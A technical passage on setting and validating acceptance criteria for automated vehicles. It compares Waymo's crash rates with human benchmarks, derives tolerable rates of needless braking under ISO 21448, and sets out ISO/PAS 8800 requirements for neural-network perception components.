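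A researcher can remove minor crashes from the fleet's record instead of adding crashes to the human one. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept the 159 crashes (22%) that they marked yes or maybe. This method depends on judgement and on narratives that are often vague. As a check, they looked at whether the police had been involved, which was the case in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of the rest.

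### Roads, places and times

Madala and colleagues criticise acceptance criteria for often resting on averages across regions and ignoring the operational design domain and driver characteristics. The table shows how much the region alone can matter. The corrected injury rate in San Francisco is 3.3 times the national rate, while Maricopa's is almost the same as the national rate. A robotaxi in San Francisco with four injury crashes per million miles would be well below the local human rate but at more than double the national one.

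Road type has a smaller effect on the average, but it can change the result of a comparison. Police recorded 3.43 crashed passenger vehicles per million miles on all American roads. Without highways and interstates the rate is 4.10, or 19% higher, which implies a rate of about 1.3 on the highways themselves. A car that drives mostly on highways will therefore look safe compared with an average over all roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a claim that one group of cars crashed 43% less often than a group with less automation. After it adjusts for the different amounts of freeway driving, the difference falls to 10%. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the earlier work to freeways and provides human crash rates for them.

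The human crash rate for "San Francisco" also depends on where the boundary is drawn. For 2022, Scanlon and colleagues give a police-reported rate of 5.86 for the county, whereas Teoh and colleagues give 2.55 for the urbanized area, which reaches well beyond it. The two studies also include different vehicles, so geography may not explain the whole gap. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate from 2022 to 2024, 1.56, was 35% lower than that of human drivers in the urbanized area. The same Waymo rate would be 73% lower than the county's 2022 rate.

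Nor do a fleet and a city's residents drive in the same neighbourhoods. To allow for this, an analyst can divide the city into small areas and weight the human crash rate $\lambda_j$ in each area $j$ by the fleet's share of miles there, $w_j$:

$$\lambda_{\text{benchmark}}=\sum_j w_j\,\lambda_j.$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average rate is 3. A robotaxi service with three quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5, which weights the two areas by the service's own mileage. Waymo applies this kind of weighting to the benchmarks it publishes.

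No such weighting exists for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The mileage data are annual averages, so nobody can use them to calculate hourly crash rates. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars do worse at night or that they do more of their driving then. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, analyses fatal crashes by type, road class and time in the 50 most populous American urban areas.

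### Cars and drivers

A new robotaxi has modern brakes, airbags and crash structures, while the average human-driven car is years older, so some of the robotaxi's advantage may come from the vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among all drivers. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Since Waymo's own rate is the same in both comparisons, drivers of the newer cars must have had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, which is a real difference but small compared with the gap between human drivers and the fleet.

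The choice of drivers is harder to correct for. In *Normalizing Crash Risk*, adjusting for the age of the cars' owners raised the reported crash rates by 11%. The largest open question is whether to include drunk, drugged and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues include them because the result then shows how people actually drive, but they accept that a comparison with how well a person *could* drive is just as legitimate. A positive risk balance requires a comparison with actual driving, while the "competent and careful" standard requires one with how well a person could drive.

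To exclude impaired drivers, an analyst must remove both their crashes and their miles. If they account for a share $q$ of crashed vehicles and a share $m$ of miles, the rate for everyone else is

$$\lambda_{\text{unimpaired}}=\lambda\,\frac{1-q}{1-m}.$$

With invented shares of $q=20\%$ and $m=2\%$, the rate falls by 18%; with $m=10\%$, it falls by 11%. Waymo says it publishes no such benchmark mainly because the mileage data are missing. It does compare its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver when assessing collision avoidance, but not when reporting crash rates. IIHS reported in August 2026 that police usually fail to note phone use in their crash reports, so for distraction $q$ is uncertain too. Excluding impaired drivers would also leave in some of the crashes they cause, because a sober driver's car hit by a drunk driver still counts as a crashed vehicle, as does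 a robotaxi hit by one.

### A driverless fleet against the benchmark

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, first compared its cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. They later extended the study to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Both studies passed peer review. The latest figures, on Waymo's website, use the same general method and cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in the car, on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, to the end of June 2026.

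Teoh and colleagues cover a shorter period, 2021 to 2024, and about 50 million of these miles. They use the same federal crash reports but chose the crashes and built the human benchmark themselves. They have some familiarity with Waymo's methods, since staff of Waymo and Teoh's organisation helped write *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which gives recommendations for such studies.

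| Source | Outcome | Fleet, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 77–85% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
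| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |

Waymo publishes its intervals only as charts, so the intervals in the table are approximations. They treat the human rate as exact and the fleet's crashes as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare, independent events. They therefore reflect only chance variation in the fleet's crash count and leave out any error in the benchmark.

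That error can be large. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, a fivefold difference. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, weights the rate towards the busier parts of the city and uses the county instead of the urbanized area. Yet the reductions are fairly close, at 90% and 76%, partly because Waymo also counts more of its own crashes. Both analyses therefore find that the fleet does better than human drivers, despite their quite different methods. An acceptance criterion, however, is an absolute rate, and a developer who took it from Waymo's benchmark would get a limit five times looser than from Teoh and colleagues'.

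The most telling criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. In a preprint on all American operators, Jang calculated the share of crashes above a fixed severity that involved an injury: 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with someone on board. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. The adjustment is imperfect because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different hours.

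Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag result is good evidence that empty seats do not explain the whole reduction in injuries, but it does not show how much of that reduction comes from better driving. This matters for an acceptance criterion because a car that meets a limit on injuries per mile while half its trips are empty might exceed it with a passenger on every trip.

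Rear-end crashes are the most relevant to needless braking, and the fleet's advantage is smaller there. Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 expected at the human rate. That is a 48% reduction, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Crashes in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo car from behind, which needless braking would make more common, were only 40% less frequent, and the 95% interval for that reduction just includes zero.

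Jang also checked whether driverless cars were unusually often stationary when another car hit them from behind. They were stationary in 52% of such crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is mildly reassuring, although some of the driverless cars that were still moving may have been braking hard when they were hit.

These reductions cannot be generalized to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, that were at least possibly reportable to the police, but they could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection is inadequate for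 continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion. The results also combine many versions of Waymo's software, and dividing the miles among versions would make each estimate less certain.

### Which severities the data can support

Waymo's record supports a claim that its fleet has lower rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments than the average human driver in the same areas. It also supports this claim for serious injuries and deaths combined, but on the basis of about 3 crashes, where the human rate predicts about 58. Individual cities can have far too few crashes to support such a claim. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues found that the fleet's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two Waymo crashes.

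The data do not yet support a claim about fatalities alone. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none either. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from the national human rate. If the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers, it needs 6.4 million miles for police-reported crashes, 240 million for serious injuries and 1.45 billion for deaths. Even with a tenth of the human fatality rate, it would need 340 million miles, more than Waymo has driven.

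Waymo gives the same reason for not reporting deaths separately. It instead cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results apply to particular past crashes and do not give a rate of deaths per mile.

These sources give the developer of the car that brakes at shadows a human rate of injuries or deaths for a given place and class of road, but no human rate per pass under a bridge in low sun. Highway agencies estimate miles driven, not passes under bridges, and police reports cover collisions, so a driver who brakes for a shadow with nobody behind leaves no record.

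## From a rate of harm to a rate of hazardous behaviour

To turn an acceptance criterion for injuries or deaths into a limit on needless braking, a developer must estimate how often needless braking leads to harm. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448, which is guidance and not a requirement, gives an example. The developer breaks the path from behaviour to harm into steps, estimates a probability for each step and divides the acceptance criterion by the product of these probabilities.

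Before this stage, the developer screens out behaviours that need no acceptance criterion. A behaviour is screened out if, for every hazard it can cause, people can generally control the hazard or it generally causes no harm. Needless braking still needs a criterion, because a rear-end collision is neither reliably avoidable nor harmless. Putze and colleagues consider this screening a step back from ISO 26262, which grades severity and controllability and also rates exposure. They point out that a hazard can be controllable "in general" and still occasionally cause harm, and that ISO 21448 does not explain why a yes-or-no judgement is enough.

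### Exposure, control and severity

The formula in Annex C.2 is

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C).$$

$A_H$ and $R_{HB}$ are rates per hour or kilometre, and the other three terms are probabilities. $P(E\mid HB)$, the exposure, is the chance that the circumstances are dangerous when the hazardous behaviour occurs. For needless braking, it is the chance that another vehicle is close behind. $P(C\mid E)$ is the chance that nobody can then avert the outcome, so $C$ stands for a *lack* of control. $P(S\mid C)$ is the chance that the uncontrolled situation causes harm of the severity that the acceptance criterion covers.

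Suppose a van is close behind in one needless braking out of ten, its driver fails to stop or swerve in one of ten such cases, and one in a hundred of the resulting collisions kills someone. All three figures are invented. Out of 10,000 needless brakings, 1,000 then happen in front of a van, 100 end in a collision and one ends in a death. With a criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour, the tolerable rate is

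$$R_{HB}=\frac{A_H}{P(E\mid HB)\,P(C\mid E)\,P(S\mid C)}=\frac{10^{-7}}{0.1\times0.1\times0.01}=10^{-3}\text{ per hour},$$

or one needless braking in 1,000 hours. A limit on deaths in 10 million hours has become a limit on an event that a test fleet can observe.

If the developer also has a criterion for injuries, that criterion needs a separate calculation with a different severity factor. If the limit is $10^{-5}$ injuries per hour and 40% of collisions cause an injury, the tolerable rate of the braking is $10^{-5}/(0.1\times0.1\times0.4)=2.5\times10^{-3}$ per hour. The limit derived from fatalities is stricter, so it applies.

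Errors in the three probabilities multiply. If each is twice as high as the developer believes, one needless braking in 1,250 ends in a death, and a car at the permitted rate of $10^{-3}$ needless brakings per hour exceeds the criterion eightfold. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula does not account for confidence in each factor. They find this tolerable where the criterion comes from a benchmark without confidence bounds, but think including it would strengthen the argument.

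### The emergency-braking example

ISO 21448's example for automatic emergency braking does not use these probabilities. It permits at most one needless braking in the average distance between human rear-end collisions, $B=M/A$. With the invented figures used earlier, this distance was 5 million kilometres.

Two factors adjust this distance. The safety factor, $\kappa_1$, is greater than one. The correction for justified braking, $\kappa_2$, is less than one and discounts collisions in which the driver ahead had to brake. Such collisions provide little evidence about needless braking, since a car must brake for a child in the road even if someone behind is too close. If braking was justified in 60% of the collisions, a developer could set $\kappa_2=0.4$ and count only 40,000 of the 100,000 collisions, which raises the distance to 12.5 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 then doubles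 it to 25 million kilometres. Accident statistics rarely include the share of justified brakings, so the developer has to estimate it, for instance by simulation.

In terms of Annex C.2, the example sets every probability to one, which makes the comparison conservative. With the probabilities from the running example, one needless braking in a hundred leads to a collision, so the same criterion permits one needless braking in 250,000 kilometres instead of one in 25 million. This calculation omits the severity factor because the benchmark counts collisions whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer who keeps the direct comparison must show a rate a hundred times lower, but does not have to defend any estimate of exposure or control.

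The comparison is conservative only for rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues mention that unintended braking may also cause people inside the vehicle to fall. This can happen on an empty road, so rear-end statistics would not include it. In a shuttle bus with standing passengers, falls could be more common than injuries from rear-end collisions.

### What the formula leaves out

Putze and colleagues found three faults in Annex C.2 that go beyond the simplifications of an example. One is that the last two factors omit conditions. By the chain rule of probability, they should be $P(C\mid E,HB)$ and $P(S\mid C,E,HB)$. The shorter forms are correct only if, once a van is close behind, the reason for the danger does not affect what follows.

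For the shadow it probably does make a difference, because when the car brakes due to low sun ahead, the van's driver is looking into the same sun and may react late. If drivers fail to avert the collision in 30% of these cases, compared with 10% in ordinary traffic, the tolerable rate falls to about $3.3\times10^{-4}$ per hour. A developer who used the 10% from general traffic data would allow $10^{-3}$ per hour and accept three times the intended death rate.

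Annex C.2 also traces a single behaviour to a single harm, although several behaviours can usually cause the same harm. The running example allocates the whole $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour to needless braking. In the invented town, where people drive 20 million hours a year, a rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour means 20,000 needless brakings and two deaths a year. Human drivers caused two deaths in total, and any death from another behaviour, such as overlooking a pedestrian, would add to the car's two. The figure of $10^{-3}$ is therefore right only if needless braking is the only way the car can cause a death, or if the criterion covers only deaths from needless braking.

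Werling and colleagues avoid this problem in BMW's framework by reserving a provisional fraction of the overall criterion for each hazard. If needless braking is allotted a tenth of $10^{-7}$, its tolerable rate is $10^{-4}$ per hour. The developer chooses the fractions and can give more to a hazard that is hard to reduce, provided the total stays within the criterion.

The remaining fault is in the statement that the three probabilities are "known from field data", as if they were properties of traffic alone. They also depend on the automated vehicle. A car that drives more slowly than the traffic around it will more often have somebody close behind. One that brakes gently gives the van's driver more time, and one that uses motorways more often will have its collisions at higher speeds. All three probabilities can therefore change during training as a learned policy's driving changes.

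Data from human drivers are thus an uncertain guide. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also makes this point. Putze and colleagues raise it as an objection to a case study by de Gelder and colleagues, who estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a prescribed route. An automated car might choose another route or keep a different distance. Putze and colleagues conclude that the developer must validate every probability, not just $R_{HB}$, for the particular system, or at least justify treating that probability as independent of the system.

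### A sum over triggers, behaviours and events

Their replacement for the formula is an upper bound. Let $T$ be a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour, $E$ a hazardous event and $H$ the harm. A hazardous event is the moment at which a hazard coincides with conditions that allow it to cause harm, such as hard braking with a van close behind. The bound is

$$P(H)\le\sum_{E,B,T}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

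Each term follows one chain from trigger to harm, and every probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. The sum covers all known combinations. If the criterion covers only harm of a certain severity, each term is also multiplied by $P(S\mid H,E,B,T)$. The criterion is met if the right-hand side is below it. All probabilities must refer to the same period, such as an hour of driving. For events this rare, the probability in one hour is almost equal to the hourly rate.

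Putze and colleagues use sheets of ice on a truck's roof to show why a sum is needed. An automated car behind the truck can hurt its occupants in two ways. In the first, its sensors may not recognise the ice, so it does not drop back and is too close when a sheet falls. In the second, the falling ice triggers a badly designed evasive manoeuvre. If another vehicle is alongside, the car's basic accident avoidance may cut the manoeuvre short, and the ice hits the car. The table adds invented probabilities to the two chains.

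| Step | Ice lying on the roof | Ice falling |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, per hour of driving | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Hazardous behaviour, given the trigger | Does not drop back: 0.2 | Swerves badly: 0.5 |
| Hazardous event, given the behaviour | Ice falls while the car is too close: $10^{-3}$ | Vehicle alongside: 0.4 |
| Injury from the ice, given the event | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Product, per hour | $10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |

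The bound is $3\times10^{-8}$ injuries per hour. If the criterion for this harm were $2\times10^{-8}$, a developer who considered only the car's following distance would calculate $1\times10^{-8}$, half the permitted risk, and approve a car that may exceed the limit. The same swerve can also cause a side collision or make the car roll over on an icy road, but these are different harms, and each has its own sum.

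The true probability may be lower than the bound because the chains can overlap. A car that follows too closely may also swerve when the ice falls, and if the ice then injures someone, the sum counts that injury twice. The developer can subtract the overlap, but each correction requires estimating and validating another probability. For rare events the double counting is usually small, and leaving it in keeps the bound conservative.

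More seriously, the inequality holds only if every injury comes from a chain on the list. If nobody has thought of a mattress on a car's roof, the calculated figure omits its contribution and is no longer an upper bound on the total risk. ISO 21448 therefore also requires evidence about unknown scenarios, and recommends exploratory driving and long fleet tests to gather it.

The ice example also shows that exposure depends on the system. A car designed for traffic jams, or one that can drive itself only while following another vehicle, will be behind a truck more often than a car that can drive itself anywhere. Its hourly probability of encountering ice on a truck's roof is therefore higher, even with the same winter weather and the same trucks.

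The developer can choose coarser steps. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, gives a variant that leaves out the hazardous event:

$$P(H)\le\sum_{B,T}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(H\mid B,T).$$

The developer could simulate many instances of needless braking in realistic traffic and count the collisions, without first defining "close behind". This removes one estimate, but the developer can no longer tell whether collisions are rare because few vehicles follow closely or because their drivers react well.

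### Separating the trigger from the error

The tolerable rate itself can also be split. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed a method for this, which ISO 21448 adopted in Annex C.6.3.2, as Betschinske and colleagues report. It applies when a behaviour can occur only after a certain trigger. The standard's example is a collision after a late or missed detection, which requires an object to be there in the first place. The expected rate of the behaviour is then

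$$\mathbb{E}[HB]=P(HB\mid \text{trigger})\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{trigger}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\text{trigger}]$ is the number of triggers per hour or kilometre.

Suppose the car passes under a bridge in low sun once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour, and that shadows are the only cause of needless braking. To stay within $R_{HB}=10^{-3}$ per hour, it may brake needlessly on at most $10^{-3}/0.02=5\%$ of these passes. The developer can estimate the two rates separately, using route recordings to measure how often the trigger occurs and repeated drives under bridges in the right light to measure how often the car brakes. Most ordinary driving can be left out of the second estimate because it adds no relevant evidence.

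Both estimates are uncertain, so the method uses an upper confidence limit for each. The developer might find, with 97.5% confidence, that the car encounters the trigger at most 0.025 times per hour. Using this limit instead of the best estimate lowers the permitted share of needless brakings from 5% to 4%. If tests then show, also with 97.5% confidence, that the true share is below 4%, the chance that at least one of the two conclusions is wrong is at most 5%. The developer can then claim, with at least 95% confidence, that the car meets the tolerable rate.

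Werling and colleagues use a related calculation at an earlier stage, first assuming that the hazardous behaviour happens every time the situation occurs. If the resulting risk is a small fraction of the acceptance criterion, they can accept it without further measures. The shadow would fail this check. If the car braked needlessly on every pass and one braking in 10,000 caused a death, the risk would be $0.02\times10^{-4}=2\times10^{-6}$ deaths per hour, twenty times the criterion. To meet the criterion, the car would have to brake needlessly on no more than one pass in twenty, or 5%.

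A trigger can also lie inside the software. In an earlier study, Betschinske, Schrimpf and two co-authors examined false collision predictions, in which an emergency braking system wrongly calculates that a crash is coming. Only some of these predictions lead to braking. If one in 50 does, a limit of $10^{-3}$ needless brakings per hour corresponds to $10^{-3}/0.02=0.05$ false predictions per hour, or one in 20 hours. A test can measure this higher rate much sooner.

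The figure of one in 50 is difficult to estimate because the developer must observe some needless brakings, and the method was meant to avoid relying on such rare events. The study's simulations confirmed that this requires additional data. The proposed remedy is to run the current software on recordings from earlier systems. This works only if the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new sensors would. Betschinske and colleagues list proving this as an open problem, and they know of no established method for adjusting a probability measured on an earlier system to a new one. A new camera or a software update may therefore invalidate the conversion.

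### Finding the probabilities

Putze and colleagues left open how to obtain the values in their bound. Putze later presented a comparison of traffic data, proving grounds and simulation as sources for each value, and none suited them all. Traffic recordings can show how often a van follows closely, for example, but not how often a car that does not yet exist will brake for a shadow. A proving ground can show the braking, but the test engineer sets the van's following distance there.

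*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) explains why the frequency of a trigger, $P(T)$, is hard to estimate even though weather records and maps exist. Someone has to define the trigger in measurable terms, with a unit, boundary values and a way to establish the true value. For example, "low sun" has to be defined by an angle and a "dark shadow" by a contrast. Weather forecasts, crash data and road maintenance reports are produced for other purposes and seldom contain these quantities. Triggers also depend on each other. A wet road reflects low sun, so multiplying the frequencies of wet roads and low sun may give the wrong frequency for the two together.

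It can be equally unclear whether a supposed trigger causes the behaviour. Low sun is common during the evening rush hour, when dense traffic makes cars brake often anyway, so a simple comparison of braking rates would attribute some of the effect of traffic to the sun. In *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, Neurohr (2023) proposes to estimate such effects with causal models and data from a driving simulator, where the developer can change the angle of the sun and keep everything else the same. Whether the effect is the same on a real road depends on how faithfully the simulated camera reproduces glare and shadow.

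Another approach reduces the number of chains that the developer has to list. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020) proposed a hazard analysis adapted to automated driving in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies it to pedestrians. The norm sets a minimum average time between accidents of a given type and severity. The developer divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by this minimum to get the highest permitted probability of such an accident per encounter. If the car meets a pedestrian every 10 hours on average and the norm is 1,000,000 hours, at most one encounter in 100,000 may end in such an accident.

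The limit applies to the accident, so every behaviour that can cause it counts towards the limit, including late braking, swerving and failing to see the pedestrian. The calculation is separate for each type of road. In one urban example in the 2022 paper, the average time between accidents was 200,000 hours instead of the required 1,000,000, so the system was not allowed to drive at the speed being assessed. However, the time between encounters still depends on where and when the car drives, and the developer has to work out separately which behaviour to improve.

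Yu, Wang and colleagues went furthest towards actual numbers in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They began with a limit of $6.8\times10^{-7}$ per hour, based on the US accident rate, and asked how often a car's perception may miss a vehicle ahead. To estimate the exposure, they took pairs of vehicles from recordings of highway traffic and simulated whether the following car would crash if it failed to detect the one in front for a set time. They then chose a permitted miss rate for each range of distances to keep the total risk within the limit and minimise the test distance.

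For a one-second lapse, the permitted rate is about $5\times10^{-6}$ misses per hour for vehicles within 25 metres and $1.6\times10^{-3}$ at 175 to 200 metres, about 300 times higher. A single rate for all distances would be too strict for sensing distant vehicles or too lenient for sensing near ones. Yu and colleagues also add up the contributions of different errors, as Putze and colleagues recommend. But they keep the short forms $P(C\mid E)$ and $P(S\mid C)$, and they assume that the planning software and the actuators contribute almost nothing to the risk.

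Their check of a tracking program also shows how easily units get mixed up. They report that it missed vehicles in $1.38\times10^{-4}$ of the frames and conclude that it meets the limit for 25 to 50 metres, $5.87\times10^{-6}$ per hour. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of frames and not an hourly rate. At ten frames per second, the reported share would be about five missed frames an hour. A single missed frame is much less dangerous than a one-second lapse, so the program may still be good enough, but the comparison does not establish that.

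The experiment also leaves out nonexistent objects that the perception system reports. Yu and colleagues reason that a car obeying their safe-distance rules would respond to such an object with little risk of a collision. That may be true of frontal collisions, but the main danger when a car brakes for a nonexistent object is being hit from behind. Their miss rates therefore set no limit on this error, and the developer still has to derive that limit from $R_{HB}$.

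## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the learned component

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with translating limits on the vehicle into requirements on the neural network inside it. The car that brakes at shadows, for example, may do so at most once in 1,000 hours, or on at most 5% of its passes under a bridge in low sun. The network produces labels, bounding boxes or steering commands many times a second, and its developers need requirements on those outputs before they can train or test it.

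### From the vehicle to the network

The developer starts from the safety requirements that vehicle-level engineers allocate to the AI system. The developer must also define the *input space*, meaning everything the system must be able to handle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, divides this space into two parts. The semantic part describes the world, such as bridges, low sun and wet roads, and the syntactic part describes the data, such as image size and resolution.

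The developer then refines the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements. As Hawkins summarises the clause, each one must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. For example, a requirement that the network withstand hard-edged shadows traces to a known triggering condition. The developer must justify the refined requirements and tell the vehicle-level team if the AI system meets them in only part of the input space. That team can then exclude the difficult conditions from the operational design domain or add another sensor.

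About ten pages of the final draft cover refinement for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. The headings include managing uncertainty, restricting wrong outputs, and designing metrics and thresholds. Uncertainty is hard to avoid because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a shadow from an obstacle. The training examples therefore serve as part of the specification, and tests may reveal requirements that the developers never wrote.

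*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the sources of requirements can be combined. Its example is a module that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take both hands off the wheel. The hazard arises when the module identifies the road as a motorway but the car is on an ordinary road nearby. The function received no integrity level under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but the residual risk still had to be assessed under ISO 21448. The initial requirement, to use diverse sensing to keep the car within its permitted area, contains no number. The numbers below are illustrative.

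| Source of the requirement | Derived requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of 5 m, noisy images or moderate weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas |
| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, the system alerts the driver and slows the car |
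| Known insufficiency | The system checks camera calibration and GPS drift every ten minutes |

The meaning of the reliability requirement depends on how errors are counted. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 1% of those is 1,800. The limit of one false classification is consistent with that figure only if an unbroken run of wrong outputs counts as one error, in which case a single error could last six minutes.

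To connect these figures to the vehicle, Abbaspour and colleagues have the developer measure the module's performance, estimate the resulting risk and compare it with a vehicle-level limit, for instance $10^{-6}$ undesired events per kilometre. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens a requirement, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet that limit, at most one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to an undesired event.

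### BSI's stop-sign detector

Hawkins follows a camera-based detector of traffic signs through a whole development cycle. The software cleans up each image and may reject a bad one, then draws a box around each object and classifies it by sign type. A database combines the results with data from other sensors, and a separate component decides what the car does.

The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, to which Hawkins assigns no value. Dividing this by the number of stop signs that the car expects to meet gives a permitted probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, the system architect also specifies how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely. Braking distance determines how early they must come. From these considerations Hawkins states three requirements:

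- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A detector can reach 95% and still miss some signs entirely. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera running at ten frames a second records about 58 images. Missing the sign in three of them is harmless if the car needs only a few detections. But a detector also reaches 95% if it misses one sign in twenty in every frame, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and always detects the others. With that detector, a car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles misses five of them. The developer therefore has to limit how misses cluster as well as how often they occur.

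False detections, which can make the car stop for a nonexistent sign, raise the same problem. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean 360 an hour. If the car brakes only after five false frames in a row, and errors in successive frames are independent, it would brake needlessly about $4\times10^{-6}$ times per hour, far below the $10^{-3}$ allowed for the car in the shadow example. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign, or the shadow of a bridge, stays in view for seconds and can cause errors in many successive frames.

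Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one score for the network, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, and a report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. A score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the detector finds 90% of signs. Misses and false alarms endanger different people, and two networks can reach the same score with different proportions of each. Hawkins therefore requires the developer to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

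The score must also hold across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of sign obstruction and three of sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or less than one image per class per combination on average. The data requirement excludes the many combinations that are not viable in practice, but the developer still needs synthetic images to fill gaps such as heavy rain.

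Other data requirements concern relevance and accuracy. The images come from Germany, but the car will drive in the United Kingdom, so the developer removes signs that do not apply in the UK. The images also come from a different camera model with comparable performance. Staff learn to draw each box around the entire sign, even when part of it is hidden, and their work is checked at random.

The developer retrains a network from an autonomous truck, which is faster than training a new one. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), warns that such retraining changes the network's behaviour, so earlier proofs of safety no longer apply. Hawkins avoids this problem by testing the finished network on new data. The data is collected by people who had no part in the network's development and includes extra difficult cases, such as obscured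 signs in fog and low light.

The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. To use this result, the developer must relate that level to a visibility distance on real roads. If heavy fog is denser than that, the network meets its requirement only in part of the input space, and the vehicle-level team may have to keep the car off foggy roads.

### Numbers within an argument

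ISO 26262 sets a target of 10 FIT for hardware with the most demanding safety requirements, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for an assurance argument, a reasoned case for the safety of one particular AI system. ISO explains in the introduction to the draft that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk.

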